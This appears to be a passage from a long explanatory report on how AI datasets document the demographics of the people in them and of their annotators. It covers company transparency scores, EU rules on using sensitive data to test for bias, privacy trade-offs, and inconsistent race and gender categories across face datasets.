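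The 24% rate for age is more than three times the 7.3% in recent NLP papers, but Wang and colleagues counted datasets on a single sensitive subject, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted annotation tasks of every kind, many of which only checked a model's output. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also required a paper to give actual values, which may explain part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues are especially concerned about crowdsourced datasets. Researchers may choose a large pool of crowd workers to capture a range of opinions, but a large pool is not necessarily diverse, and without demographic data nobody can check whether it is. Thirteen datasets had only one annotator per item at some stage of the work, so there was no second judgement to compare those labels with.

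Even complete demographics may not be enough if the dataset contains only final labels. Of the 135 datasets, 48 settle disagreements by simple majority and nine discard items on which annotators disagree. A reader might learn that half the annotators were women but not whether men and women voted differently. To show that, the dataset needs to include individual labels and link each to an anonymous annotator, as FHIBE does for its images.

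Useful documentation can be short. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which covers sexism in social media videos, describes its six annotators in a table of a few lines. Four were women and two were men. Three were under 30 and three were over. Five were native speakers of Peninsular Spanish and one of Mexican Spanish. Four worked in or studied linguistics, one was an adjunct professor and one was a doctoral student in science communication. Anyone planning to use the dataset on Mexican videos can see that only one annotator was likely to know the local slang well. However, details this specific about so few people could also identify them.

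### What AI companies disclose

Companies that develop chatbots also depend on human judgements, but they disclose little about where those come from. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, based on their flagship models. Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power.

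One of the 34 is about the people who produce training data. It covers how the company pays them, where they are and what labour protections they have. A company could earn the point without reporting their age, gender, ethnicity or education. It also covers only data used to build the model, so it seems to exclude people who rate a finished model, for instance to see whether it beats a competitor's.

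OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. OpenAI wrote its own report for the index. Anthropic and xAI did not, so the researchers searched those companies' websites, technical papers and model cards (the documents that accompany a model's release). Their scores therefore reflect how little these public documents revealed about how the companies built their models. The totals do not show which points a company earned, but a company with three or fewer is unlikely to have disclosed much detail about its annotators.

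IBM did far better, with 95 points out of 100. That total is the sum of the highest scores any company achieved in the index's three parts (34, 28 and 33), so IBM must have earned all 34 points for resources, including the one for data labour. That point does not show that outsiders can find out who IBM's annotators were, because the index generally also awards a point when a contract with another company prevents disclosure, as long as the developer explains the obligation clearly.

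The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, perhaps partly because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describes training data as opaque in all three editions. In 2025, companies tended to score poorly on data acquisition, the group of indicators that includes data labour.

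### Open datasets of preferences

Some researchers have published preference data along with information about the people who gave it. The best-known example is PRISM, released in 2024. Kirk and colleagues recruited a demographically balanced group of people to have conversations about values and rate answers from 21 language models. Zhang and colleagues call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, and describe the annotators of two other widely used datasets as unrepresentative.

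The Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries as the researchers' survey. The researchers balanced the annotators in each country by age, gender and ethnicity. The survey's participants had to match the national population on more characteristics, including education and region, so its findings about a country's preferences are useful for checking the dataset but don't describe its annotators.

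In the sexism dataset of 348 annotators, each group of six saw different tweets, so a difference between groups could come from the people or from the tweets. Community Alignment avoids this problem by having at least ten people judge each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so that researchers can compare different people's choices on the same question. Annotators also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

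Knowing who the raters are helps only if the answers they choose between really differ. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same everyday prompts as the people in their survey. They compared the answers on two contrasts that sociologists use to study cultures: traditional versus secular values, and concern with security versus self-expression. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and together they matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

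This is a problem for preference datasets because researchers usually generate the candidate answers by sampling from models like these. Among sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, 15% included a traditional answer and 30% included a security-minded one. When the Community Alignment researchers instead asked one model to write four answers that reflected diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, and they used this method to build their dataset. With the usual method, a religious annotator might choose among four secular answers, and the dataset would record a preference for one of them.

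## Why the information goes missing

The Community Alignment researchers could balance their annotators by age, gender and ethnicity because they recruited them and could ask for these details. But many datasets pass through several hands before a developer uses them, and demographic information can go missing at each step.

### From collection to reuse

Some demographic information is never collected. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets are scraped from websites or social media, and that their creators have no way to ask the people in them who they are or whether they consent. They recommend that creators read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, and work with specialists such as anthropologists, who know how to collect demographic information. This advice does little for a team about to download millions of photographs, but it helps a team about to recruit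 volunteers, which can still add a question about age or first language.

In other cases somebody has the information but does not pass it on. The Cancer Imaging Archive may be an example. Fewer than half of its studies include any demographic information, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded many of them and requires researchers to submit Inclusion Enrollment Reports on their participants' race, ethnicity and sex. Dulaney and Virostko therefore suggest that some researchers collected the information but did not upload it with the scans. They infer this from the funding rules and did not count how many studies it applies to. They recommend asking the people who supplied the scans for the reports, which would also show how often this happened.

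Those reports would fill only part of the gap. A report on a study's participants might show that a fifth of them were Black, but it cannot show which scans came from those participants unless someone can link it to individual patients. It may also cover people whose scans never reached the archive.

A developer who hires annotators through a contractor may receive only the labels, while the contractor knows the workers' ages and countries. The transparency index by Wan and colleagues allows for contracts that stop a developer from disclosing such details.

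Information can also disappear at release, when creators remove fields to protect privacy. The archive's upload process includes a de-identification step with an option to keep each patient's sex, age and ethnic group. An uploader who is in a hurry or unsure of the hospital's rules can leave it unselected. Dulaney and Virostko suggest selecting this option by default. This would probably save a lot of information with little effort, but in a small study of a rare cancer, those three facts might identify a patient unless the uploader noticed and opted out.

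Reuse causes further losses. Audits by Hua and colleagues and the *Copycats* team found that copies of medical datasets often lack the age and sex data that came with the originals. Even when the original documentation survives, it may become inaccurate as the dataset changes. Suppose a speech dataset has 10,000 recordings, half of them from women, and a quality filter removes 10% of the men's recordings and 30% of the women's. The new version has 4,500 recordings from men and 3,500 from women, so women's share is now 44%, but the documentation still lists it as 50%. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each updated version, but the person who filters a dataset often did not write the original datasheet.

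The easiest way to merge several tables is to keep only the columns they share, so a single source without ages can remove the ages from all the others.

Information about a dataset may be hard to piece together even if the dataset was never merged with others. Nunes and colleagues had to check each gait dataset's paper against its official documentation, its access page and sometimes its code repository. When several records described the same dataset, they used the most complete one and filled gaps from the others. They recorded a detail only if it was explicit in one of these sources. A developer who downloads the files and reads only one of these sources will usually know less than the reviewers did.

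### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data except in narrowly defined cases, such as when the person has explicitly consented. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated extract from the EU's AI Act, lists the categories: race and ethnicity, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. The ban does not cover age, sex or nationality, but these are still personal data, and an organisation needs a lawful reason to hold them.

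This makes it hard to test for racial bias. An employer that wants to know whether a CV-screening tool rejects more applicants of one ethnicity needs data that the law generally stops it from using. The AI Act of 2024 included an exception for this purpose in Article 10(5), but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that it covered only providers of high-risk systems. Providers are the companies that develop a system, and high-risk systems include many used in areas such as hiring and credit.

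The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) broadened the exception from 27 July 2026, moving it from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and extends to providers and deployers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The lawmakers reasoned that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets legislation lift the Article 9 ban. They also noted that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, or arise in tools outside the high-risk class, such as software that assesses applications for public permits.

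An organisation may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data (replace names and other direct identifiers with codes), control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed sensitive data.

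While the change was under negotiation, the EU's data protection authorities wanted the exception to apply only where it was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was serious enough, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, put the strict necessity test back into the text.

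Article 4a therefore helps with testing but does little for documentation. A developer can add ethnicity labels to a test set, measure error rates for each group and fix the problems it finds. It is not allowed to release the labels with the dataset or, on a plain reading, to show them to an outside auditor. Once the labels are deleted, later users of the dataset find no ethnicity field. The company records why it used the data, but it keeps those records for regulators and need not publish them.

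The new article does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but Orrick notes that their obligations now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that the rules do not define the practice of bias detection, which adds to developers' legal uncertainty. Companies must prove that they strictly need sensitive data for a test that nobody has specified, which gives them a reason to avoid collecting any.

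A second set of amendments, to the GDPR itself, is still a proposal. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament's position is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

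According to KIberblick, a German news site about AI, the member states want sensitive data to remain in training data only incidentally, and companies could not collect it on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. These rules would not help anyone who wants to record ethnicity deliberately. They could also make scraped text harder to describe, because a developer who found people's statements about their own religion would have to remove them.

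Under the same position, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal data when held by a recipient who could not identify the people in it. This might make it easier to send a dataset with its demographic fields to a known research group. It would help less with public downloads, because the publisher cannot know whether every recipient would be unable to identify those people.

The law probably explains only a small part of the missing information. Most studies in the Cancer Imaging Archive come from the United States, where the GDPR seldom applies. About 58% of the archive's human studies lack patients' ages, which the GDPR does not treat as a special category. Legal limits could help explain the gap between the reporting of sex and race in the medical audits, but the gap also appears in American data.

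### Time, credit and legal exposure

Documenting a dataset is more work for its creators than it is worth to them. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creating a datasheet always takes time and that organisations will have to change their routines to accommodate it. Creators may spend less time answering one-off questions about the dataset and can present themselves as open and accountable, but most of the benefit goes to other people, who can use the datasheet to choose a suitable dataset. Gebru and colleagues expect creators to write datasheets only if doing so fits the way they already work, and accept that some teams will document less as a result.

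Legal exposure is another cost. A datasheet may reveal proprietary information by accident, or give someone grounds for a complaint.

While developing the datasheet, Gebru and colleagues gave their questions to product teams at two large American technology companies and helped some of them fill in datasheets for their own data. The teams tended to avoid questions about legal and ethical matters when these were in a separate section, so the researchers removed the section and spread its questions across the stages of building a dataset. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no. On the advice of outside lawyers, they stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, so that nobody had to make a legal judgement.

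This suggests that some teams were willing to describe what they had done but not to assess it in writing. The evidence is thin because the researchers were revising a questionnaire, not running a study, and they do not say how many teams there were or how many questions each skipped. They also did not test whether the new wording led to fuller answers about demographics in particular.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 study of industry practitioners by Holstein and colleagues, found that many practitioners look first at their datasets when a system turns out to be unfair, but may struggle to find the source of the problem. Gebru and colleagues cite the study for this finding and for the point that the demographic labels needed to detect bias may be unavailable, partly for privacy reasons. The practitioners who look for this information are therefore often not the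 people who could have recorded it.

### The case against collecting

There are good reasons not to collect demographic data. A researcher might, for example, take a woman's photograph from the web and put it in a dataset without her consent. Adding her ethnicity or sexual orientation would then create a sensitive record that she does not know exists. If the record leaked or someone connected it to her name, she would be harmed by data collected to help a developer test a product.

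She also has no practical way to undo it, because the publisher cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, an article on ztfr.eu, similarly argues that the GDPR's right to object becomes largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

Demographic labels collected with good intentions can later be used for other purposes. An evaluator can use ethnicity labels on faces to compare error rates, but somebody else can use the same labels to train a system that picks out members of an ethnic minority in a crowd.

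Information also goes missing when the categories do not fit the people being described. A non-binary speaker in a dataset with only "male" and "female" must accept a wrong label or leave the field blank. If someone else assigns the label, the speaker does not get that choice.

The risk of being identified is greatest for small groups, which are often the groups fairness testing is supposed to protect. Even at the highest share of transgender and non-binary speakers that Sheppard and colleagues found, a dataset of 200 speakers would include only two or three, and an acquaintance might recognise one of them from their age and accent.

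A system can discriminate by a characteristic it has no data on, although people sometimes add the weaker argument that it cannot. Ceccon and colleagues explain that other details act as proxies, meaning that they correlate with the missing characteristic. For example, a first name on a CV or a person's browsing history can reveal gender. To measure how strong the proxies are, the researchers train a classifier to predict the protected characteristic from everything else in the record. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means that it separates the groups perfectly.

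Proxies also weaken the privacy case for deleting a field. If the rest of the record predicts ethnicity almost perfectly, removing the ethnicity column hides very little. A dataset's creators could test for this before deciding what to remove, but they would need ethnicity labels for at least a sample of people.

### Publishing totals instead

Creators who lack demographic information about each person in a dataset can still describe the people as a group. Gebru and colleagues give the example of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, where demographic information is available for the workforce as a whole but not for individual employees. The workforce figures are a good guide only if the people whose emails are in the collection resemble the rest of the staff.

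Much of the objection does not apply to totals, because they contain no individual labelled records that could be leaked or used for training. If the totals come from voluntary questions, nobody's demographics have to be guessed by a stranger. A table may still identify someone who is the only person in a cell, but the creators can merge or leave out such cells.

What totals cannot support is subgroup evaluation. Suppose a dataset has one item for each of *N* people, of whom $n_g$ belong to group *g*, and a system makes *E* errors. Without individual labels, all we know about the number of errors on the group, $e_g$, is that

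$$\max(0,\; E-(N-n_g)) \;\le\; e_g \;\le\; \min(E,\; n_g)$$

If a system makes 80 errors on 1,000 people, 100 of them in the group, $e_g$ could be anything from 0 to 80. With these totals, the system might make no errors on the group and fail for 8.9% of everyone else, or fail for 80% of the group and nobody else.

Totals show whether a group is too small, but skewed labels may be a more serious problem, and to detect them an evaluator needs to know which records belong to the group. Ceccon and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. In some runs they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Having too few members of the group did less harm than researchers usually assume, while wrong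 labels combined with strong proxies could do far more.

A better compromise for testing is for the creators to keep the individual labels, run the tests themselves and publish error rates by group, as the FHIBE team could do for disability. This depends on the creators remaining willing to run tests for other people and being allowed to keep the labels. A developer relying on Article 4a may not keep them once it has corrected the bias.

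Creators can explain why a field is missing with almost no privacy risk, as MIMIC's rule on ages above 89 shows. But a user who learns that a hospital removed ethnicity for privacy still does not know which ethnic groups the scans come from. Creators may also not think to give a reason. The datasheet has a question about missing information and the reasons for it, but the question excludes information that creators removed intentionally.

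Privacy concerns are easiest to address for annotators. Researchers usually recruit them and can ask them questions, which they can decline to answer. Researchers can then report totals for the whole group without linking anyone to particular labels. Only very small teams would need broader categories. Yet NLP papers rarely report even annotators' ages, so privacy seems unlikely to be the main reason for the omission.

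## How categories differ from one dataset to another

Even datasets that describe people's race and gender may not be comparable, because each team chooses its own categories and its own way of assigning people to them. This is clearest in face datasets. Researchers build many of them to test whether a system works equally well for different groups, so they have to define the groups.

### Five ways to label a face

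| Dataset | Race or ethnicity categories | Gender | Source of the race labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian | Male, female | Paid workers who looked at each photograph, plus a check with a model |
| RFW (Racial Faces in-the-Wild) | Caucasian, African, Asian, Indian | No labels | Nationality for Asian and Indian; a commercial face classifier for the other two |
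| BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) | White, Black, Asian, Indian | Male, female | Software that guessed from names and faces, then four experts |
| LAOFIW (Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild) | Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, Indian subcontinent, East Asia | Men and women in roughly equal numbers | Search terms, then sorting by hand |
| DiveFace (also spelled DivFace) | Europe and the Americas; sub-Saharan Africa with India; East Asia | Male, female | Ancestral origin and physical characteristics |

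FairFace and RFW used different criteria to label a person Indian. In FairFace, at least two of three paid workers had to think that the person looked Indian. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built RFW from photographs of celebrities and identified Indian people by the nationality listed in Freebase, a public database of facts. For the Caucasian and African groups, they used Face++, a commercial face classifier, and kept a person only if it assigned the same race to most of their photographs.

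Robinson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild*, first listed people using a program that predicts ethnicity from names. They narrowed the list with software that estimates ethnicity and gender from faces, and four face recognition experts then kept only the people and photographs that all of them accepted. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, searched Bing for 43 origins such as "German" and "Polish", together with words like "man" and "girl". They sorted the resulting 14,000 images by hand into four groups, chosen because they look distinct from one another.

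These methods select different people. If Freebase listed a British actor with Indian parents as British, RFW would not count the actor as Indian, but BFW's name software might well do so. Some people from north-east India look East Asian to outsiders, so they could be labelled Indian in RFW and East Asian in FairFace. BFW's experts removed everyone they disagreed about, which probably left few people whose ethnicity strangers find hard to judge.

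DiveFace has the broadest categories. One of its three groups contains people with origins in "Sub-Saharan Africa, India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, among others". *SensitiveNets* (2019), which introduced the dataset, says the groups were chosen to maximise the differences between them. It acknowledges that the world has more than 5,000 ethnic groups, and reports that software can tell the three apart with up to 98% accuracy. That accuracy is no reason to think that a system that works for Nigerians will work for Indians. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 2% of the African faces in the group and 10% of the Indian ones. If the two are equally common, the group's error rate is 6%, which overstates the rate for African faces and understates it for Indian ones.

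Two papers describe DiveFace's categories differently. *SensitiveNets* groups Latin America with Europe and North America, while *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) includes only Latin Americans of European origin. A Mexican of Indigenous descent therefore fits a category only under the first description.

People who reuse a dataset may rename its categories. Robinson and colleagues write of gender and ethnicity in BFW, but *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) calls them sex and race. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) compares two sets of facial expressions, CAFE and AffectNet. CAFE's participants chose their own race from five groups. For AffectNet, the researchers predicted race with a FairFace model that has seven categories. They renamed its "White" category "European-American", although the images come from internet searches and presumably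 show many people who are not American. European-Americans make up 40.4% of CAFE's training images by self-report and 67.3% of AffectNet's by the model's predictions.

### How rarely anyone defines the categories

Most creators of face datasets have not explained their choices. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, read the documentation of 92 image databases that appeared in facial analysis papers from 2014 to 2019. They found nothing about race or gender for 34 databases, and only a description of the database as a whole for 25. The other 33 labelled every image for gender, and 15 of those also labelled race.

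For these 33, the researchers checked whether the documentation gave a source for the categories, such as a citation, and whether it described how someone had applied them:

| What the documentation contained | Race (15 databases) | Gender (33 databases) |
|---|---|---|
| A source and a description of the labelling | 3 | 2 |
| Only a description of the labelling | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 9 | 29 |

The test was not demanding. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of official portraits of politicians, passed on gender because its creators explained that they used "male" and "female" to match existing systems and benchmarks. An annotator could not use that explanation to decide how to label an ambiguous face.

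Racial categories varied widely between datasets, but gender categories hardly varied. The Radboud Faces Database had two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Every database except one treated gender as male or female, and in that one 5% of faces were "unsure".

MORPH is a dataset of photographs from public records, which listed 33 people as different races in different photographs. MORPH's creators explain that they gave some of these people their most common label and others the label the team agreed on after looking at the pictures. If neither method worked, they chose "Other". Without this explanation, a user would assume that everyone's label came from the records.

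Scheuerman and colleagues collected their papers in December 2019, and some newer datasets are better documented. Like FairFace's creators, Robinson and colleagues described how they labelled BFW and explained that they started from US census categories. They also call such labels oversimplified.

### Testing whether the same names mean the same thing

Four of the five face datasets have categories that look equivalent. Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether they are in *One Label, One Billion Faces*. The study is dated, since it used datasets from 2018–2020 and ResNet-50, a standard neural network at the time. A newer model would probably score differently. But the labels it examined are still in use. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of models that process both images and text, uses FairFace's seven race categories.

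Khan and Fu reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset's labels learns the rules its annotators followed, so comparing classifiers is a way to compare those rules. They used four categories: Black, White, Asian and Indian (or South Asian). To fit FairFace into these categories, they merged its East Asian and Southeast Asian groups. They used only 71,781 of its faces, presumably because those labelled Latino or Middle Eastern fit none of the four categories. They left out DiveFace because its categories were incompatible with theirs.

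For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the faces and tested it on the other 20%. They then tested it on the other three datasets. These are the shares of faces for which the classifier's answer matched the dataset's label:

| Trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | **0.903** | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.722 |
| FairFace | 0.779 | **0.857** | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.810 |
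| LAOFIW | 0.830 | 0.644 | **0.809** | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| RFW | 0.895 | 0.748 | 0.781 | **0.930** | 0.808 |

The BFW classifier's score fell from 0.903 on its own data to 0.722 on other datasets, while the FairFace classifier's fell only from 0.857 to 0.810. Guessing at random among four equally common categories would give 0.25, so the datasets' categories overlap substantially. But the BFW classifier's predictions differ from FairFace's labels for more than a third of FairFace's photographs.

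A fall in accuracy does not prove that the labelling rules differ, because some images are harder to classify. Every classifier trained on another dataset did worst on FairFace, and the LAOFIW classifier did better on BFW and RFW than on its own data. The BFW classifier's score on its own data may also be too high. BFW has 25 photographs of each of 800 people, and the researchers seem to have split it by photograph, so the classifier may have been tested on people who also appeared in its training data. Khan and Fu also found that how well a classifier transferred depended much more on the number of different people in a dataset than on the number of images.

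### Agreement beyond chance

To see which categories caused the trouble, Khan and Fu ran all four classifiers on the same faces and measured how far they agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which runs on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). For face *i*, if $n_{ij}$ of the *n* classifiers choose category *j*, the share of pairs of classifiers that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

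If three of four classifiers answer "White" and the fourth answers "Asian", three of the six possible pairs agree, so $P_i$ is 0.5. Averaging over all the faces gives $\bar{P}$, and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, usually the sum of the squared shares of each category among all the answers. With four equally common categories, $P_e$ is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If pairs of classifiers agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80.

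Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. White scored lowest on only two of the datasets, BFW and FairFace, and South Asian scored lowest on the other two. The lowest single score was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace.

Khan and Fu suspected that the high score for Black faces came from a narrow range of faces in the datasets, not from Black people being easier to identify. To test this, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the categories are supposed to cover:

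| Ethnic group | Region | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In every region, the classifiers agreed far more about one group than the other. Khan and Fu concluded that each category contains a stereotype, and that people who do not match it fall between categories. They suggest that the Ethiopian result may arise partly because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so datasets full of photographs from the United States may contain few East Africans.

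These kappas need careful reading because the usual estimate of chance agreement doesn't work for a single ethnic group. If the classifiers call nearly every Korean face Asian, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, and kappa drops to about 0 even though the classifiers almost always agree. Khan and Fu presumably used a different chance level. If it was 25%, the Korean score of 0.96 means that pairs of classifiers agreed about 97% of the time, and the Balochi score of 0.35 means they agreed about 51%.

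The samples are also small. With 27 faces, changing the answers for a single face could move kappa by up to 0.05. That is not enough to explain the gap between Korean and Balochi faces, but the choice of photographs might explain some of it. Khan and Fu picked the photographs by hand from lists of public figures, pictures of festivals and the work of travel photographers. The Balochi faces may have no correct answer, because the Baloch homeland extends into Iran and the list of four names has no Middle Eastern category.

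### Conflicting rules or different pictures

Classifiers could disagree because annotators followed different rules or because each classifier had trained on different kinds of faces. To distinguish these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts with no faces in common and trained a new classifier on each part. If the disagreement came mainly from too few examples, classifiers trained on a third of the data should have agreed less.

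Most of the classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with each other more than the four original classifiers did. On BFW's faces, for example, the four original classifiers had a kappa of 0.673. The three trained on parts of RFW had a kappa of 0.823 and the three trained on parts of FairFace had 0.700, even though each had seen only a third as many faces. On every other test set, the classifiers trained on parts of BFW, FairFace and RFW also agreed more than the original four. Khan and Fu took this as evidence that each dataset has its own fairly consistent rules, and that the rules conflict.

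LAOFIW was the exception, since its three classifiers always agreed less than the original four. It is the smallest of the datasets, not counting duplicate photographs of the same person. The study used 9,906 of its faces, so each classifier had only about 3,300 to learn from. Its rules might be less consistent, or there might be too few faces for the classifiers to learn them.

A second test supports the view that the disagreement is systematic. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could measure how consistently the classifiers gave one person the same race. A person with 25 photographs gets 100 predictions from the four classifiers, and if 90 are "White", the consistency score is 0.9. Many people had almost no odd predictions, while a substantial number had conflicting predictions across their photographs. Random mistakes would have given many people a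 few odd predictions each.

The split cannot fully separate the rules from the pictures, because the three parts of a dataset come from the same source. If RFW contains few people of a certain kind, so will each third of it, and the three classifiers will probably make the same mistakes about them. Black women may be one such group. According to *SensitiveLoss* (2020), women make up less than 10% of RFW's African group and about 35% of the others, although Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in gender when they checked the four groups with Face++. A classifier trained on mostly male African faces might misjudge Black women in another dataset even if both sets of annotators had followed the same rules.

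Khan and Fu cite research that gives other reasons to expect the rules to conflict, showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others and that observers agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black. Users of a dataset can seldom check for these effects. *A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites a survey in which only five of 113 computer vision publications gave any demographic information about annotators.

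### Measuring skin tone instead

Datasets can avoid disputes over race by recording skin tone instead. The best-known scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, comes from dermatology and has six levels based on how readily skin burns or tans in the sun. PPB's creators chose it because they considered racial labels unstable and because default camera settings suit lighter skin. Three annotators labelled each politician, a dermatologist decided the final type, and the researchers grouped the types into "lighter" and "darker".

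Robinson and colleagues point out that such labels are hard to collect because they require several experts. Software is cheaper, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that other researchers later used it to give FairFace's images a Fitzpatrick label with only two values. These labels describe the colour of a face in a photograph, not how the person's skin reacts to the sun.

The Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades and makes finer distinctions among darker skin. It measures only colour, so annotators need no medical knowledge, but they still have to match a face under particular lighting to a swatch.

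Software can also calculate skin tone directly from an image. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is the lightness of the skin in the image, from 0 to 100, and $b^*$ is how yellow it is. Higher angles mean lighter skin. If $L^*$ is 70 and $b^*$ is 15, the angle is 53°. If the same person stands in the shade and $L^*$ falls to 55, the angle falls to 18°, and under the usual cut-offs their category would change from "light" to "tan".

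Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin colour instead of race in FairFace but rejected it, mainly because race has many dimensions and skin colour only one. They also argued that lighting affects measurements of skin colour, that skin colour varies greatly within each race, and that a person's skin colour can change over time. When they measured the individual typology angle, a numerical measure of skin colour, for the faces in FairFace, it could not distinguish East Asian faces from White ones.

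This limits what a skin-tone test can find. Kärkkäinen and Joo mention Nikon cameras that asked "did someone blink?" when Asian users took photographs. A test that compared only lighter and darker skin could miss that fault, because it would group many of the affected people with White users. For a camera that underexposes dark skin, skin tone is the better measure, because a racial category such as "Indian" can include people with very light and very dark skin.

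### Asking people, or asking how alike they look

Another option is to let people describe themselves. The largest such effort among the face datasets discussed here is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025), whose participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry.

FHIBE's ancestry field records where people say their families came from, and its pronoun field records how they want others to refer to them. Neither is quite the same as race or gender. Self-description also leaves out how a person looks to strangers. Khan and Fu cite other researchers' argument that racial categories cannot be ignored because people are affected by the category others believe they belong to. For example, police may stop a man who describes himself as mixed because an officer sees him as Black. A researcher studying this would need the label others give him as well as his own.

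Self-description is also rarely possible for photographs from the web. In an earlier Sony project, Andrews and colleagues tried to avoid categories altogether. They showed annotators three faces at a time and asked which person looked least like the other two, collecting 638,180 judgements about 4,921 faces from 1,645 annotators. A model trained on the answers described each face with 22 numbers instead of a label.

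Some familiar categories reappeared even though the model had seen no labels for them. When people looked at the faces that scored highest on each number, several of the numbers matched descriptions such as "black", "east asian", "female" and "elderly". The choice of faces may have contributed to this, since the researchers had used ethnicity predictions from a FairFace model to pick a varied set.

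These numbers show differences of degree that a single label hides, but they measure only resemblance. To calculate an error rate for Black women from them, researchers must first decide which scores count as Black and which as female. People also disagree about resemblance. When 22 to 25 people judged the same three faces, the most popular answer received 65.5% of the votes on average, and Andrews and colleagues found that annotators' backgrounds influenced their choices. Each judgement comes with the annotator's age, gender, nationality and ancestry, so other researchers can study that influence.

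### Sex and gender in health data

Categories cause similar problems in datasets that contain no faces. In the audit by Singhal and colleagues, 15 of the 24 Alzheimer's datasets had information on sex and six on gender. Sex usually refers to the body and gender to social role or identity, so a study of hormones needs data on sex, while a study of who cares for patients at home may need data on gender. But a column headed "gender" that contains only "male" and "female" may just be a copy of the sex on a hospital record. Scheuerman and colleagues found that some face databases used the two words interchangeably.

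The Alzheimer's counts for sex and gender are hard to combine, so anywhere from 15 to 21 of the 24 datasets could have at least one of the two. Singhal and colleagues recommend that dataset creators distinguish clearly between sex and gender and state when they did not collect one of them.

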